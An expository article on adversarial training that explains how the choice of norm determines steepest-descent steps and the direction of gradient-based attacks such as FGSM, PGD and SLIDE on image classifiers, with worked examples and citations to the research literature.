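# Steepest descent and the choice of norm in adversarial training

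## Norms, dual norms and steepest descent

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberate changes to an input do not change the model's answer. An adversarial example is an input that has been changed in this way and that the model now gets wrong. In their conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter give a well-known example in which an image classifier labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. After a certain noise pattern, multiplied by 0.005, is added to the photograph, the classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. An attacker has to search for such a pattern rather than add random noise, and Mądry and Kolter compare it to a needle in a haystack.

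The search for an adversarial input is easy because, like training, it can use the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how badly a classifier does on an example, and it has one gradient with respect to the model's weights and another with respect to the input. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition of an adversarial perturbation for a classifier with two classes. The model computes a score $\varphi(x)$ for an input $x$ and predicts the sign of that score. An adversarial perturbation is a vector $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$ for which $\varphi(x+\delta)$ and $\varphi(x)$ have different signs. Which perturbations count as small depends on both the norm $\|\cdot\|$,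 which measures their size, and the radius $\varepsilon$, which limits it.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this definition into a training objective. For $m$ training examples with inputs $x_i$ and correct labels $y_i$, it reads

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(w,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i),$$

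where $w$ stands for the weights and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss on example $i$, and computing it means attacking the model. The outer minimum is training. The maximum sits inside the minimum, so the attacker moves second: the weights are already fixed when the attacker picks a change, and each example gets a change of its own. In practice one alternates. Hold the weights fixed and look for damaging changes to a batch of inputs, then hold those altered inputs fixed and update the weights.

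The min-max form is much older than deep learning, and Mądry and colleagues trace it through robust optimization back to Abraham Wald. Their contribution was to interpret earlier attacks and defences as approximate solutions to this one problem. For example, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step towards the inner maximum, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many.

Mądry and colleagues preferred this objective to defences built around particular attacks because it comes with a guarantee. If the worst-case loss on an example is small enough, no change within the radius can fool the model on that example, whatever method the attacker uses. However, the loss of a neural network is not a concave function of the input, so a search may stop before finding the worst change and underestimate the worst-case loss. To investigate this, they started PGD from 100,000 random points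 around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They concede that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist. Linear models avoid this problem because their inner maximum has an exact formula, which is a large part of why the theory starts with them.

The radius $\varepsilon$ matters as much as the form of the objective. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the inner maximum disappears and the objective reduces to that of ordinary training. Faghri and colleagues point out that when $\varepsilon$ is large enough, every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of every training point, so the best a model can do is always predict the more frequent label.

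### Three norms and their unit balls

A norm assigns a size to every vector. Only the zero vector has size zero, doubling a vector doubles its size, and the size of a sum never exceeds the sum of the sizes. Three norms do most of the work in this field. For a vector $v$ with $d$ entries they are

$$\|v\|_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} |v_i|, \qquad \|v\|_2 = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} v_i^2\Big)^{1/2}, \qquad \|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|.$$

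All three belong to the family $\|v\|_p = (\sum_i |v_i|^p)^{1/p}$ with $p \ge 1$, the last of them as the limit when $p$ grows.

The unit ball of a norm is the set of vectors of size at most 1, and its shape is the easiest way to tell the norms apart. In the plane, the l1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, the l2 ball is the ordinary disc, and the l-infinity ball is a square with corners at $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. The diamond fits inside the disc, and the disc inside the square. In any dimension, a corner of the l1 ball has one coordinate equal to $\pm 1$ and the rest zero, while a corner of the l-infinity ball has every coordinate equal to $\pm 1$. The corners matter because a linear function on either of these balls always reaches its maximum at some corner.

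In high dimension, the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms can give very different sizes for the same change to an input, so a radius means little unless its norm is stated. If an attacker shifts every entry of an input with $d$ entries by $\varepsilon$, the change has size $\varepsilon$ in the l-infinity norm, $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ in the l2 norm and $\varepsilon d$ in the l1 norm. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries, so the l2 size of this change is about 55 times its l-infinity size.

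Probably no norm is exactly right for images. Mądry and colleagues want the permitted set to capture what people see as similar. They use the l-infinity ball and call richer notions of similarity an important direction for future research. A slight rotation of a picture is hard to notice but changes many pixel values, and Mądry and Kolter list rotations among the changes one might want to permit. Researchers still use norms because they are simple enough to calculate with, and because a model that fails against small changes in a norm has little chance against a richer set of changes.

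### The dual norm and Hölder's inequality

Both attacks and optimizers have to solve the same small problem. Given a vector $z$, which vector $v$ of size at most 1 has the largest inner product with it? The value of that largest inner product is the dual norm of $z$:

$$\|z\|_* = \max_{\|v\| \le 1} \langle z, v\rangle .$$

For the three norms above one can solve the problem by hand. Take $z = (3, -4)$.

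Let $z = (3, -4)$, and choose $v$ with norm at most 1 to maximize its inner product with $z$. Under the l-infinity norm, each entry of $v$ can independently take any value between $-1$ and $1$. The best choice matches the signs of $z$, so $v = (1, -1)$ and the inner product is $3 + 4 = 7$, the l1 norm of $z$. Under the l1 norm, the absolute values of the entries of $v$ can sum to at most 1. The best choice puts all of this weight on the entry of $z$ with the largest absolute value, so $v = (0, -1)$ and the inner product is 4, the l-infinity norm of $z$. Under the l2 norm, the best $v$ points in the same direction as $z$, so $v = (0.6, -0.8)$ and the inner product is 5, the l2 norm of $z$.

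The dual of the $l_p$ norm is the $l_{p^*}$ norm, where $1/p + 1/p^* = 1$. The $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ norms are therefore dual to each other, and the $l_2$ norm is its own dual. Taking the dual twice gives the original norm.

Hölder's inequality follows from the definition in one line. Divide any nonzero $v$ by its own norm, and the result lies in the unit ball, so its inner product with $z$ is at most $\|z\|_{p^*}$. Multiply back and

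$$\langle z, v\rangle \le \|v\|_p \, \|z\|_{p^*}.$$

The best possible $v$ are those for which the inequality is an equality. For $p = \infty$, equality holds when every entry of $v$ has the same magnitude and the sign of the matching entry of $z$, except that where $z_i = 0$, $v_i$ can take any value with at most that magnitude. For $p = 1$, it holds when $v$ is nonzero only where $|z_i|$ is largest, with signs matching those of $z$. For $1 < p < \infty$, $v$ must match the signs of $z$ and have $|v_i|^p$ proportional to $|z_i|^{p^*}$. At $p = 2$, this makes $v$ a positive multiple of $z$.

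### Steepest descent

Let $f$ be a function to minimize and $g$ its gradient at the current point. For a small step $v$, the value changes by roughly $\langle g, v\rangle$. It makes no sense to ask for the step that lowers this quantity most, because any step that lowers it at all lowers it twice as much when doubled. One has to fix the size of the step first, and that requires a norm. The normalized steepest descent direction is

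$$v_{\text{sd}} \in \arg\min_{\|v\| = 1} \langle g, v\rangle ,$$

the unit-norm vector with the lowest inner product with the gradient. By the definition of the dual norm, that lowest value is $-\|g\|_*$. The unnormalized form multiplies the direction by the same number, so that the step is $\|g\|_*\, v_{\text{sd}}$. Either way the algorithm then multiplies by a step size $\eta$. Steepest ascent is the same thing with the sign reversed.

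A function falls fastest along its negative gradient in the l2 norm, but in general not in other norms. In the l2 norm, the normalized direction is $-g/\|g\|_2$, the dual norm of the gradient is also $\|g\|_2$, and their product is $-g$, so ordinary gradient descent is steepest descent in this norm. Other norms give other algorithms. In the table, $k$ is the index of the largest entry of $g$ in absolute value, $e_k$ is the vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere, and the last column uses $g = (3, -4)$.

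| Norm | Normalized direction | Unnormalized step | Name of the method | Step for $g = (3,-4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | $-\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\, e_k$ | $-g_k\, e_k$ | coordinate descent | $(0, 4)$ |
| l2 | $-g / \lVert g \rVert_2$ | $-g$ | gradient descent | $(-3, 4)$ |
| l-infinity | $-\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | $-\lVert g \rVert_1\, \mathrm{sign}(g)$ | sign gradient descent | $(-7, 7)$ |

The steepest unit step in each norm lowers the linear approximation by 7 for the l-infinity norm, 5 for the l2 norm and 4 for the l1 norm. These decreases are not directly comparable, because each norm measures the size of a step differently. The l-infinity step, for example, has Euclidean length $\sqrt{2}$, so its larger decrease comes from a move that is longer in Euclidean distance.

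Why multiply by the dual norm of the gradient, of all things? TTIC's *Steepest Descent and Descent Lemmas* (2026), lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, derive the factor from a slightly different problem. Instead of fixing the size of the step $h$, charge for it, and minimize

$$\langle g, h\rangle + \frac{1}{2\eta}\|h\|^2 .$$

Any step $h$ is a length $s$ times a unit vector. For any length, the best unit vector is the normalized steepest descent direction, which leaves $-s\|g\|_* + s^2/(2\eta)$ to minimize over $s$. The minimum is at $s = \eta \|g\|_*$, which gives the unnormalized step.

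This form also yields a guarantee. Suppose $f$ never departs from its linear approximation by more than $\tfrac{L}{2}\|h\|^2$, for some constant $L$ and with the size of $h$ measured in the same norm. Then one unnormalized step lowers $f$ by at least

$$\eta\left(1 - \tfrac{L\eta}{2}\right)\|g\|_*^2 ,$$

so any step size below $2/L$ makes progress as long as the gradient is not zero. The argument does not need $f$ to be convex. It does need $f$ to be smooth, and $L$ depends on the norm, so a step size that is safe for gradient descent may be far too large for sign gradient descent.

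The steepest direction need not be unique, so the definition uses "$\in$" rather than "$=$". TTIC illustrates this on the l-infinity square. For the gradient $(-1, 0.4)$, the only minimizer is the corner $(1, -1)$. For the gradient $(0, 1)$, every point on the bottom edge is a minimizer, because moving left or right doesn't change the inner product with the gradient. In the l1 norm, the steepest direction is not unique when two entries of the gradient tie for the largest absolute value.

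The definition also applies to norms outside the $l_p$ family, including norms on the weight matrices of a neural network. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and its dual norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Muon, a recent optimizer for neural networks, approximates steepest descent in the spectral norm of each weight matrix.

### Input space and weight space

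Adversarial training uses steepest descent twice, in two different spaces, and each use has its own norm. To first order, the attack and the optimizer solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \langle \nabla_x L, \delta\rangle = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_{p^*} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\|u\|_r \le \eta} \langle \nabla_w L, u\rangle = -\eta\,\|\nabla_w L\|_{r^*}.$$

On the left, an attacker changes the input $x$ to increase the loss under the perturbation norm $p$. On the right, an optimizer changes the weights $w$ by a step $u$ to decrease the loss under the weight norm $r$. The gradients with respect to $x$ and $w$ differ, and in a neural network they have different numbers of entries.

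The values of $p$ and $r$ can be chosen independently. The perturbation norm, given by $p$, is part of the threat model and determines which altered inputs the model has to withstand. The weight norm, given by $r$, depends on the optimizer, which people often choose for reasons unrelated to robustness. Someone who trains against l-infinity attacks with plain gradient descent has chosen $p = \infty$ and $r = 2$, perhaps without noticing the second choice. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) treat the two norms separately throughout *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*. In their experiments on linear models, they hold $p = \infty$ fixed and compare $r = 1$ with $r = 2$.

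The perturbation radius limits the total change to an input, however many steps the attacker takes. The weight norm measures each update separately, so it doesn't limit how far the weights move over the whole of training.

The attack's norm and the optimizer's norm are easy to confuse in linear models. If the score is $\langle w, x\rangle$, its gradient with respect to the input is $w$, so the attack's dual norm applies to the weights. An l1 norm of the weights can then appear in a formula because the attack is l-infinity ($p^* = 1$) or because the optimizer is coordinate descent ($r = 1$), and these reasons are unrelated. Moving an input along the sign of its gradient is the strongest l-infinity attack on a linear model, but updating the weights along the sign of their gradient doesn't give robustness to that attack, at least in ordinary training on linearly separable data. Faghri and colleagues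 show that, in this setting, sign gradient descent leads to the linear classifier most robust to l1 changes, and coordinate descent to the one most robust to l-infinity changes. The reason is implicit bias, the tendency of an optimizer to reach a particular solution among the many that fit the training data.

The norm $p$ governs results about the attack itself, such as the direction in which an attacker moves an input and the penalty that the attack adds to a linear model's loss. The failure of single-step adversarial training also starts in input space, where one step can miss the inner maximum. Whether a weight update lowers the worst-case loss depends on $r$ and on the weight gradient, computed at the attacked inputs. The trained classifier and its robustness on new data depend on both $p$ and $r$. For linear models, Tsilivis and colleagues find that the best $r$ for a given $p$ varies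 with the radius and with how many entries of the data are zero. A model trained against one perturbation norm may later face an attacker who uses another, which brings in a third norm.

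## How the norm decides the direction of an attack

Once an attacker knows the norm, the radius and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the best first-order change to the input follows by calculation. Write $g = \nabla_x L$ for that gradient. The best change is

$$\delta = \varepsilon\, s_p(g), \qquad s_p(g) \in \arg\max_{\|v\|_p \le 1} \langle g, v\rangle ,$$

and it raises the linear approximation of the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_{p^*}$.

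### One step in each norm

In the l-infinity norm, the steepest direction is the sign of the gradient, so the altered input is

$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),$$

which is FGSM. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, trace the method to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who had a linear model in mind. For other models the sign has a practical advantage, which is that one step already uses up the whole radius. The size of the gradient plays no part. A pixel with a gradient of 0.001 moves exactly as far as a pixel with a gradient of 4, and only a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero stays where it is.

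The l1 and l2 norms limit the combined size of the changes to all entries, so a larger change to one entry leaves less room to change the others. The l2 norm limits the sum of the squared changes. Small changes add little to this sum, so the best attack changes every entry in proportion to its gradient, which gives $\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, the gradient rescaled to length $\varepsilon$. The l1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes. Each unit of change to entry $i$ can increase the linearized loss by $|g_i|$, however much the attacker has already changed that entry, so the best attack changes only the entry with the largest $|g_i|$.

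For any $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, the last bit of budget must buy the same gain on every entry, since otherwise the attacker could do better by shifting some of it. This makes $|g_i|$ proportional to $|\delta_i|^{p-1}$. Solving for $\delta_i$ and scaling the result to size $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_{p^*}}\right)^{p^*-1}, \qquad p^*-1 = \frac{1}{p-1}.$$

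Weigand and colleagues use the same formula and treat $p=1$ and $p=\infty$ as its limits. The norm changes the direction through the exponent, which equals 1 at $p=2$, making the step parallel to the gradient. As $p$ grows, the exponent falls towards 0, so the entries' magnitudes approach the same value and only their signs differ. As $p$ falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, so the largest entry dominates the step. If several entries tie for the largest, Weigand and colleagues split the l1 step equally among them.

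The table works this out for $g = (3, -4, 1)$ and a radius of 0.1.

| Norm | Exponent | Best change to the input | First-order gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | $\infty$ (limit) | $(0, -0.1, 0)$ | 0.40 |
| $l_{1.5}$ | 2 | $(0.044, -0.079, 0.005)$ | 0.45 |
| l2 | 1 | $(0.059, -0.078, 0.020)$ | 0.51 |
| $l_3$ | 1/2 | $(0.072, -0.083, 0.041)$ | 0.59 |
| l-infinity | 0 | $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$ | 0.80 |

The l-infinity gain is 0.1 times $3+4+1$, the l2 gain is 0.1 times $\sqrt{26}$, and the l1 gain is 0.1 times 4. The gains rise with $p$ only because every row uses the same radius, so the ball for a larger $p$ contains the ball for a smaller one. In practice, people choose very different radii for different norms.

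### Radii in image dimensions

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 3,072 entries, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. A common l-infinity radius for these images is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps of a pixel. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses almost the same value, 0.03, with an l2 radius of 0.5 and an l1 radius of 12.

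A full sign step of 8/255 has an l2 length of $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}$, about 1.74, or roughly three and a half times the l2 radius of 0.5. Its l1 length is about 96, eight times the l1 radius. An attacker limited by the l2 radius can instead change a single entry by 0.5, about 16 times the l-infinity limit. The table compares these two extremes for each radius.

| Radius | Change per entry when spread evenly over 3,072 entries | Largest change to a single entry |
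|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| l2, 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.5 |
| l1, 12 | 0.004 | 1 (the full range of a pixel) |

None of these balls contains another. The l1 budget can be spread evenly, changing each entry by about one brightness step, which nobody would see, but the same budget can also change a dozen entries from 0 to 1.

To first order, the attacks increase the loss by $\tfrac{8}{255}\|g\|_1$ for l-infinity, $0.5\|g\|_2$ for l2 and $12\|g\|_\infty$ for l1, so the most damaging attack depends on the gradient $g$. A gradient spread over many pixels favours the l-infinity attack, while one concentrated on a few favours the l1 attack. If $k$ entries of the gradient have the same magnitude and the rest are zero, the l-infinity attack increases the loss more than the l1 attack once $k$ exceeds about 380.

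Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the l2 attack never has the largest gain in this comparison. Every vector satisfies $\|g\|_2^2 \le \|g\|_1\|g\|_\infty$, and $0.5^2 = 0.25$ is less than $12 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.38$. Multiplying the two inequalities shows that the l2 gain is always smaller than the geometric mean of the other two gains, and so smaller than at least one of them. This result depends on the chosen radii, and raising the l2 radius to 0.7 would be enough to break it.

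The first-order estimate fits what Maini and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 fairly well. They attacked six differently trained networks with a set of attacks for each norm. The l2 attacks did the least damage to five of the six. The exception was the network trained only on l1 attacks, which had almost no robustness in any norm.

### Repeated steps and projection

The gradient of a neural network changes as the input moves, so the direction that is best at the original image may be poor at the edge of the ball. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. With step size $\alpha$, and with $g^{(t)}$ for the gradient at $x+\delta^{(t)}$, it computes

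$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi\big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\, s_p(g^{(t)})\big),$$

where $\Pi$ returns the perturbation to the permitted set. Despite its name, the method usually doesn't follow the raw gradient. Maini and colleagues explain that gradients at the original examples are typically too small for efficient progress, whereas a steepest-ascent step has size $\alpha$ however small the gradient is.

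An attacker chooses the norm of the step and the set to project onto. Most people use the same norm for both, but the algorithm doesn't require it. Weigand and colleagues, for example, define iterated FGSM with sign steps and a projection onto any $l_p$ ball. The projection $\Pi$ always involves the $l_2$ norm, because it maps a point outside the permitted set to the point in the set with the smallest Euclidean distance to it.

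The perturbation $(0.12, -0.05, 0.02)$ lies outside the ball of radius 0.1 in all three norms, so each projection changes it.

The l-infinity projection clips each entry to the interval $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$, which gives $(0.1, -0.05, 0.02)$. The Basic Iterative Method of Kurakin and colleagues repeats a sign step followed by this clipping, and most of the literature now calls it l-infinity PGD. An entry that reaches the limit stays there until its gradient changes sign.

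If the perturbation $\delta$ is longer than $\varepsilon$, the l2 projection multiplies the whole vector by $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2$, which shortens it without changing its direction. Here the length is about 0.132, so every entry shrinks by about a quarter, and the result is $(0.091, -0.038, 0.015)$.

The l1 projection takes more work to compute. It subtracts the same amount $\eta$ from the magnitude of every entry, sets to zero any entry that would change sign, and chooses $\eta$ so that the remaining magnitudes sum to $\varepsilon$. An algorithm by Duchi and colleagues finds $\eta$ by sorting. If all three entries stayed nonzero, $\eta$ would be $(0.19-0.1)/3 = 0.03$, but this exceeds the smallest entry, 0.02, so that entry becomes zero. For the other two, $\eta = (0.17-0.1)/2 = 0.035$, and the projection gives $(0.085, -0.015, 0)$. The l1 projection therefore tends to erase small changes,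 including those made by recent steps.

For CIFAR-10 training, Maini and colleagues used step sizes of about a tenth of the radius: 0.003 for the l-infinity radius of 0.03, 0.05 for the l2 radius of 0.5, and 1 for the l1 radius of 12. They took 40 steps for l-infinity and 50 for the others, so the step lengths added up to between four and five times the radius. The attack can therefore reach the boundary with enough steps left to move along it or turn back.

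PGD's extra steps can make an attack much stronger. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Maini and colleagues used l-infinity attacks of radius 0.3 against a network trained on l2 perturbations. The network classified 68.3% of test digits correctly under FGSM but only 0.4% under PGD. The gap was much smaller for a network trained on l-infinity PGD, which classified 94.9% correctly under FGSM and 90.3% under PGD. Both attacks used the same norm and radius, so the large gap on the first network comes from how well each attack searches the ball. PGD had 100 steps and several random starting points, while FGSM had one step.

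### Why l1 attacks widen the step

The unmodified l1 steepest-ascent step makes a slow attack. Tramèr and Boneh point out in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that each iteration changes a single entry of the perturbation. After 50 iterations, the attack has changed at most 50 of the 3,072 entries. Each iteration still needs a forward and backward pass through the network to compute the gradient, which takes the same amount of computation however many entries the step changes.

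Larger steps don't help much. A step of size 1 moves a pixel entry across its whole range, and the linear approximation may be badly wrong over that distance. A step of size 0.1 is safer, but reaching a radius of 12 then takes at least 120 gradient computations.

Tramèr and Boneh's answer is the Sparse l1 Descent attack, or SLIDE, which updates many entries at once. In each iteration the attack

1. computes the gradient $g$ at the current perturbed input;
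2. finds the entries whose gradient magnitude lies at or above a chosen percentile;
3. gives each of those entries the sign of its gradient, sets all others to zero, and rescales the result to l1 size 1;
4. adds this vector times the step size to the perturbation, and projects onto the l1 ball.

If the percentile is the 99th, a step on a CIFAR-10 image changes about 31 entries. Spreading the budget over more entries lowers the first-order gain. For $g = (3, -4, 1)$ and a budget of 0.1, splitting the budget equally between the two entries largest in magnitude gives the step $(0.05, -0.05, 0)$ and a gain of 0.35, compared with 0.40 for the one-entry step. However, the attacker changes two entries with one gradient computation, and moves each of them half as far.

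SLIDE's step is a steepest-ascent step in the norm $\max\{\|v\|_1,\; k\|v\|_\infty\}$, where $k$ is the number of entries the attack updates. The unit ball of this norm limits the total absolute change to 1 and the change in each entry to $1/k$. The best step therefore changes the $k$ entries where the gradient is largest in magnitude, each by $1/k$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. With $k=1$ this is the l1 step, and with $k$ equal to the total number of entries it is a scaled sign step. SLIDE projects onto an l1 ball, so when $k>1$ its step and its projection use different norms.

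Maini and colleagues use a similar step but draw $k$ at random between 5 and 20 in each iteration. In their experiments, the randomness helped against gradient masking, which occurs when a model's gradients mislead an attacker even though the model isn't robust.

Pixel limits can also leave the one-entry attack stuck. If the entry with the largest gradient is already at 0 or 1 and the gradient points outwards, the step changes nothing, so the gradient stays the same and the next step selects the same entry. Both groups therefore exclude entries that can't move in the gradient's direction.

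Tramèr and Boneh report that SLIDE does better than the one-entry attack and matches EAD, an l1 attack that needs more computation. But an l1 attack that changes several entries per step can still miss many adversarial examples. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on l1 PGD, and it kept 69.1% accuracy against l1 PGD. The pointwise attack, which uses no gradients, cut its accuracy to 8.4% with perturbations inside the same l1 ball. The choice of $k$ can make the loss increase faster, but no step computed from gradients works well where the gradients point the wrong way.

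### Adding a step or replacing the perturbation

PGD adds each new step to the current perturbation. An attacker can instead replace the perturbation with a new one of full size. In *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, Sun treats this choice as separate from the choice between the raw gradient and the steepest direction, which gives four possible updates. Neural operators are networks that map one function to another and serve as fast substitutes for numerical solvers of differential equations, but the four updates apply to any gradient-based attack.

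The table shows each of them for one l-infinity step from $\delta = 0$, with $g = (3,-4,1)$, a radius of 0.1 and a step size of 0.03.

| | Add to the old perturbation | Replace the old perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | $\Pi(\delta + \alpha g)$ = $(0.09, -0.1, 0.03)$, gain 0.70 | $\varepsilon g/\lVert g\rVert_\infty$ = $(0.075, -0.1, 0.025)$, gain 0.65 |
| Steepest direction | $\Pi(\delta + \alpha s)$ = $(0.03, -0.03, 0.03)$, gain 0.24 | $\varepsilon s$ = $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$, gain 0.80 |

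The raw additive step looks strong here only because the gradient is large. If the gradient were a thousand times smaller, that step would be a thousand times smaller too, but the other three would not change. Sun calls the raw additive update standard PGD, but Maini and colleagues, like much of the literature on image classifiers, use that name for the additive update with the steepest direction. In the l2 norm, the two replacement updates are identical because the steepest direction is parallel to the gradient.

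If an attack starts from the original input and replaces the perturbation at each step with the steepest direction, its first step is FGSM. It then computes the gradient at the FGSM point and jumps to the corner of the ball given by the new signs. The first step puts it on the boundary of the ball, whereas an additive attack with a small step takes several iterations to get there. If the loss is linear in the input, the first jump reaches the maximum and all later jumps return to it.

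The disadvantage appears when the loss peaks inside the ball. Suppose the perturbation $\delta$ has one entry, which may range from $-0.1$ to $0.1$, and the loss is $-(\delta - 0.03)^2$. Replacement moves $\delta$ to $0.1$, where the gradient is negative, then to $-0.1$, where it is positive, and alternates between the two forever. Additive steps of size $0.01$ climb to the peak and then stay within $0.01$ of it.

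Sun's experiments show a similar trade-off. Replacement was fast and often strong in attacks on networks for two simpler problems, the Burgers equation (a one-dimensional model of fluid motion) and Darcy flow through a porous material. It could be too aggressive for a network that is applied repeatedly to its own output to predict two-dimensional fluid flow, and additive updates were more stable there. These are regression problems in which the correct output changes with the input, so the results give at most a hint about image classifiers.

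Suppose the attacker wants to move the model's output as far as possible from its output on the original input, with both input and output measured in the l2 norm. For small perturbations, replacement is then equivalent to power iteration, the classical way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most. The output changes by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The gradient of half the squared change is then $J^\top J\delta$, so each replacement multiplies the old perturbation by $J^\top J$ and rescales the result to length $\varepsilon$. The starting perturbation must be nonzero, because the gradient at $\delta = 0$ is zero. Sun stresses that the equivalence is local and holds only as long as one treats $J$ as constant.

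Between adding and replacing lies the Frank-Wolfe method, an algorithm for optimizing a function over a convex set. At each step it finds the point of the set that is best for the linear approximation, and then moves part of the way there. For a norm ball, that point is $\varepsilon\, s_p(g_k)$, so the update is

$$\delta_{k+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\delta_k + \gamma\,\varepsilon\, s_p(g_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

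With $\gamma = 1$, the update replaces the old perturbation with the steepest direction, while a smaller $\gamma$ keeps part of the old perturbation. The method needs no projection because the line segment between two points of a ball lies in the ball. If $\gamma$ shrinks over time, for instance as $2/(k+2)$ with $k$ counted from 0, the first step is exactly FGSM and later steps average over the jumps. In the one-entry example above, this averaging ends the oscillation and the perturbation settles at 0.03.

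The Frank-Wolfe update differs from PGD in more than step size, because each step also shrinks the perturbation built up by earlier steps. Suppose the gradient signs never change, and compare Frank-Wolfe at $\gamma = 0.1$ with PGD using additive l-infinity steps of size $0.1\varepsilon$. The first step is the same in both. Ten additive steps reach the boundary, while ten Frank-Wolfe steps cover only $1 - 0.9^{10}$ of the distance, about 65%. If the gradient for an entry at the limit then changes sign, the additive attack moves that entry back by $0.1\varepsilon$ and Frank-Wolfe moves it back by up to $0.2\varepsilon$.

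For the l1 ball, the Frank-Wolfe method shares the weakness of the one-entry step. Each iteration moves toward a point of the ball that changes a single entry by the full radius, so after $k$ iterations from zero the perturbation has at most $k$ nonzero entries. With a radius of 12, that point also lies far outside the range of valid pixels, unless the attacker builds the pixel limits into the permitted set. These problems may partly explain why SLIDE also did better than a Frank-Wolfe l1 attack in Tramèr and Boneh's tests.

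### The limit of vanishing steps

As the steps of an additive attack get smaller and more numerous, its path looks more like a smooth curve. The explicit Euler method approximates a curve whose velocity depends on its position by repeatedly computing the velocity at the current point and moving in a straight line for a short time. Iterated FGSM is this method with the sign of the gradient as the velocity and the step size $\alpha$ as the length of time. FGSM is the crudest version, with a single Euler step of length $\varepsilon$.

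Weigand and colleagues identify the curve behind the scheme. Let $u(t)$ be the altered input at time $t$. It starts at the original input and obeys

$$u'(t) \in \arg\max_{\|v\|_p \le 1}\; \langle \nabla_x L(u(t)),\, v\rangle .$$

At almost every moment, the input moves in a steepest-ascent direction for the norm $p$. Equivalently, its speed never exceeds 1 in that norm, and the loss rises at a rate of $\|\nabla_x L\|_{p^*}$, the fastest rate possible at that speed. Weigand and colleagues call such a path an "∞-curve of maximal slope". The infinity sign refers to the hard limit on the speed, and the curves exist for other norms besides l-infinity.

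These curves differ from ordinary gradient flow, whose speed equals the size of the gradient. Suppose a one-dimensional input starts at 1 and the loss is $-\tfrac12 x^2$, which peaks at 0. Gradient flow slows down as it approaches the peak and never reaches it. A curve of maximal slope travels at speed 1, reaches the peak at time 1 and stops there.

The two convergence results below assume that the loss is continuously differentiable in the input and that its gradient is Lipschitz, meaning the gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves.

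The first result holds for every $p$ from 1 to infinity, but only up to time $\varepsilon$. The attack divides the interval from 0 to $\varepsilon$ into $n$ equal parts and takes one steepest-ascent step of size $\varepsilon/n$ in each. As $n$ grows, there is a subsequence of these step sizes along which the attack's position at every time $t$ in the interval converges to the position on a curve of maximal slope. No projection is needed up to time $\varepsilon$, because steps with a total length of $\varepsilon$ cannot leave a ball of radius $\varepsilon$.

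Practical attacks run much longer than that. The other result covers them for l-infinity steps with clipping. It holds up to any fixed time, again for a subsequence of step sizes. Here the limiting curve also stays within the budget, so it increases the loss as fast as possible without leaving the cube.

The ideal small step goes to the point that maximizes the linear approximation of the loss while staying within $\alpha$ of the current perturbation and inside the permitted set. The proof depends on both regions being cubes in the l-infinity norm, which means that each entry has its own interval of allowed values. The best value for each entry is the end of its interval in the direction of the gradient's sign, and a sign step followed by clipping gives exactly that value.

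For the l2 norm, stepping along the gradient and projecting back does not always give the best permitted step. Suppose the permitted perturbations form a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, the current perturbation is $(0, 1)$, the gradient points along $(1, 1)$ and the step size is 0.5. Stepping along the gradient and projecting back leads to about $(0.25, 0.97)$, a gain of 0.16 in the gradient's direction. The best permitted point within 0.5 of the start is about $(0.48, 0.88)$, a gain of 0.25.

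The projection removes the part of the step that points out of the disc, so PGD in the l2 norm moves along the edge at less than full speed. For very small steps, its direction along the edge is still correct. Weigand and colleagues leave the convergence of projected attacks in norms other than l-infinity to a more refined analysis.

The smoothness assumption rules out many common networks, including those with ReLU activations, which replace negative values by zero and so create kinks where the gradient jumps. Networks with sigmoid activations, or with smooth approximations to ReLU such as GELU, are continuously differentiable, and so is the usual cross-entropy loss when it follows a softmax layer. The theorems also give no rate of convergence, so an attacker cannot use them to work out how many steps are enough. They do not guarantee that the attack reaches the worst-case loss either, because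 a curve of maximal slope can stop at a local peak.

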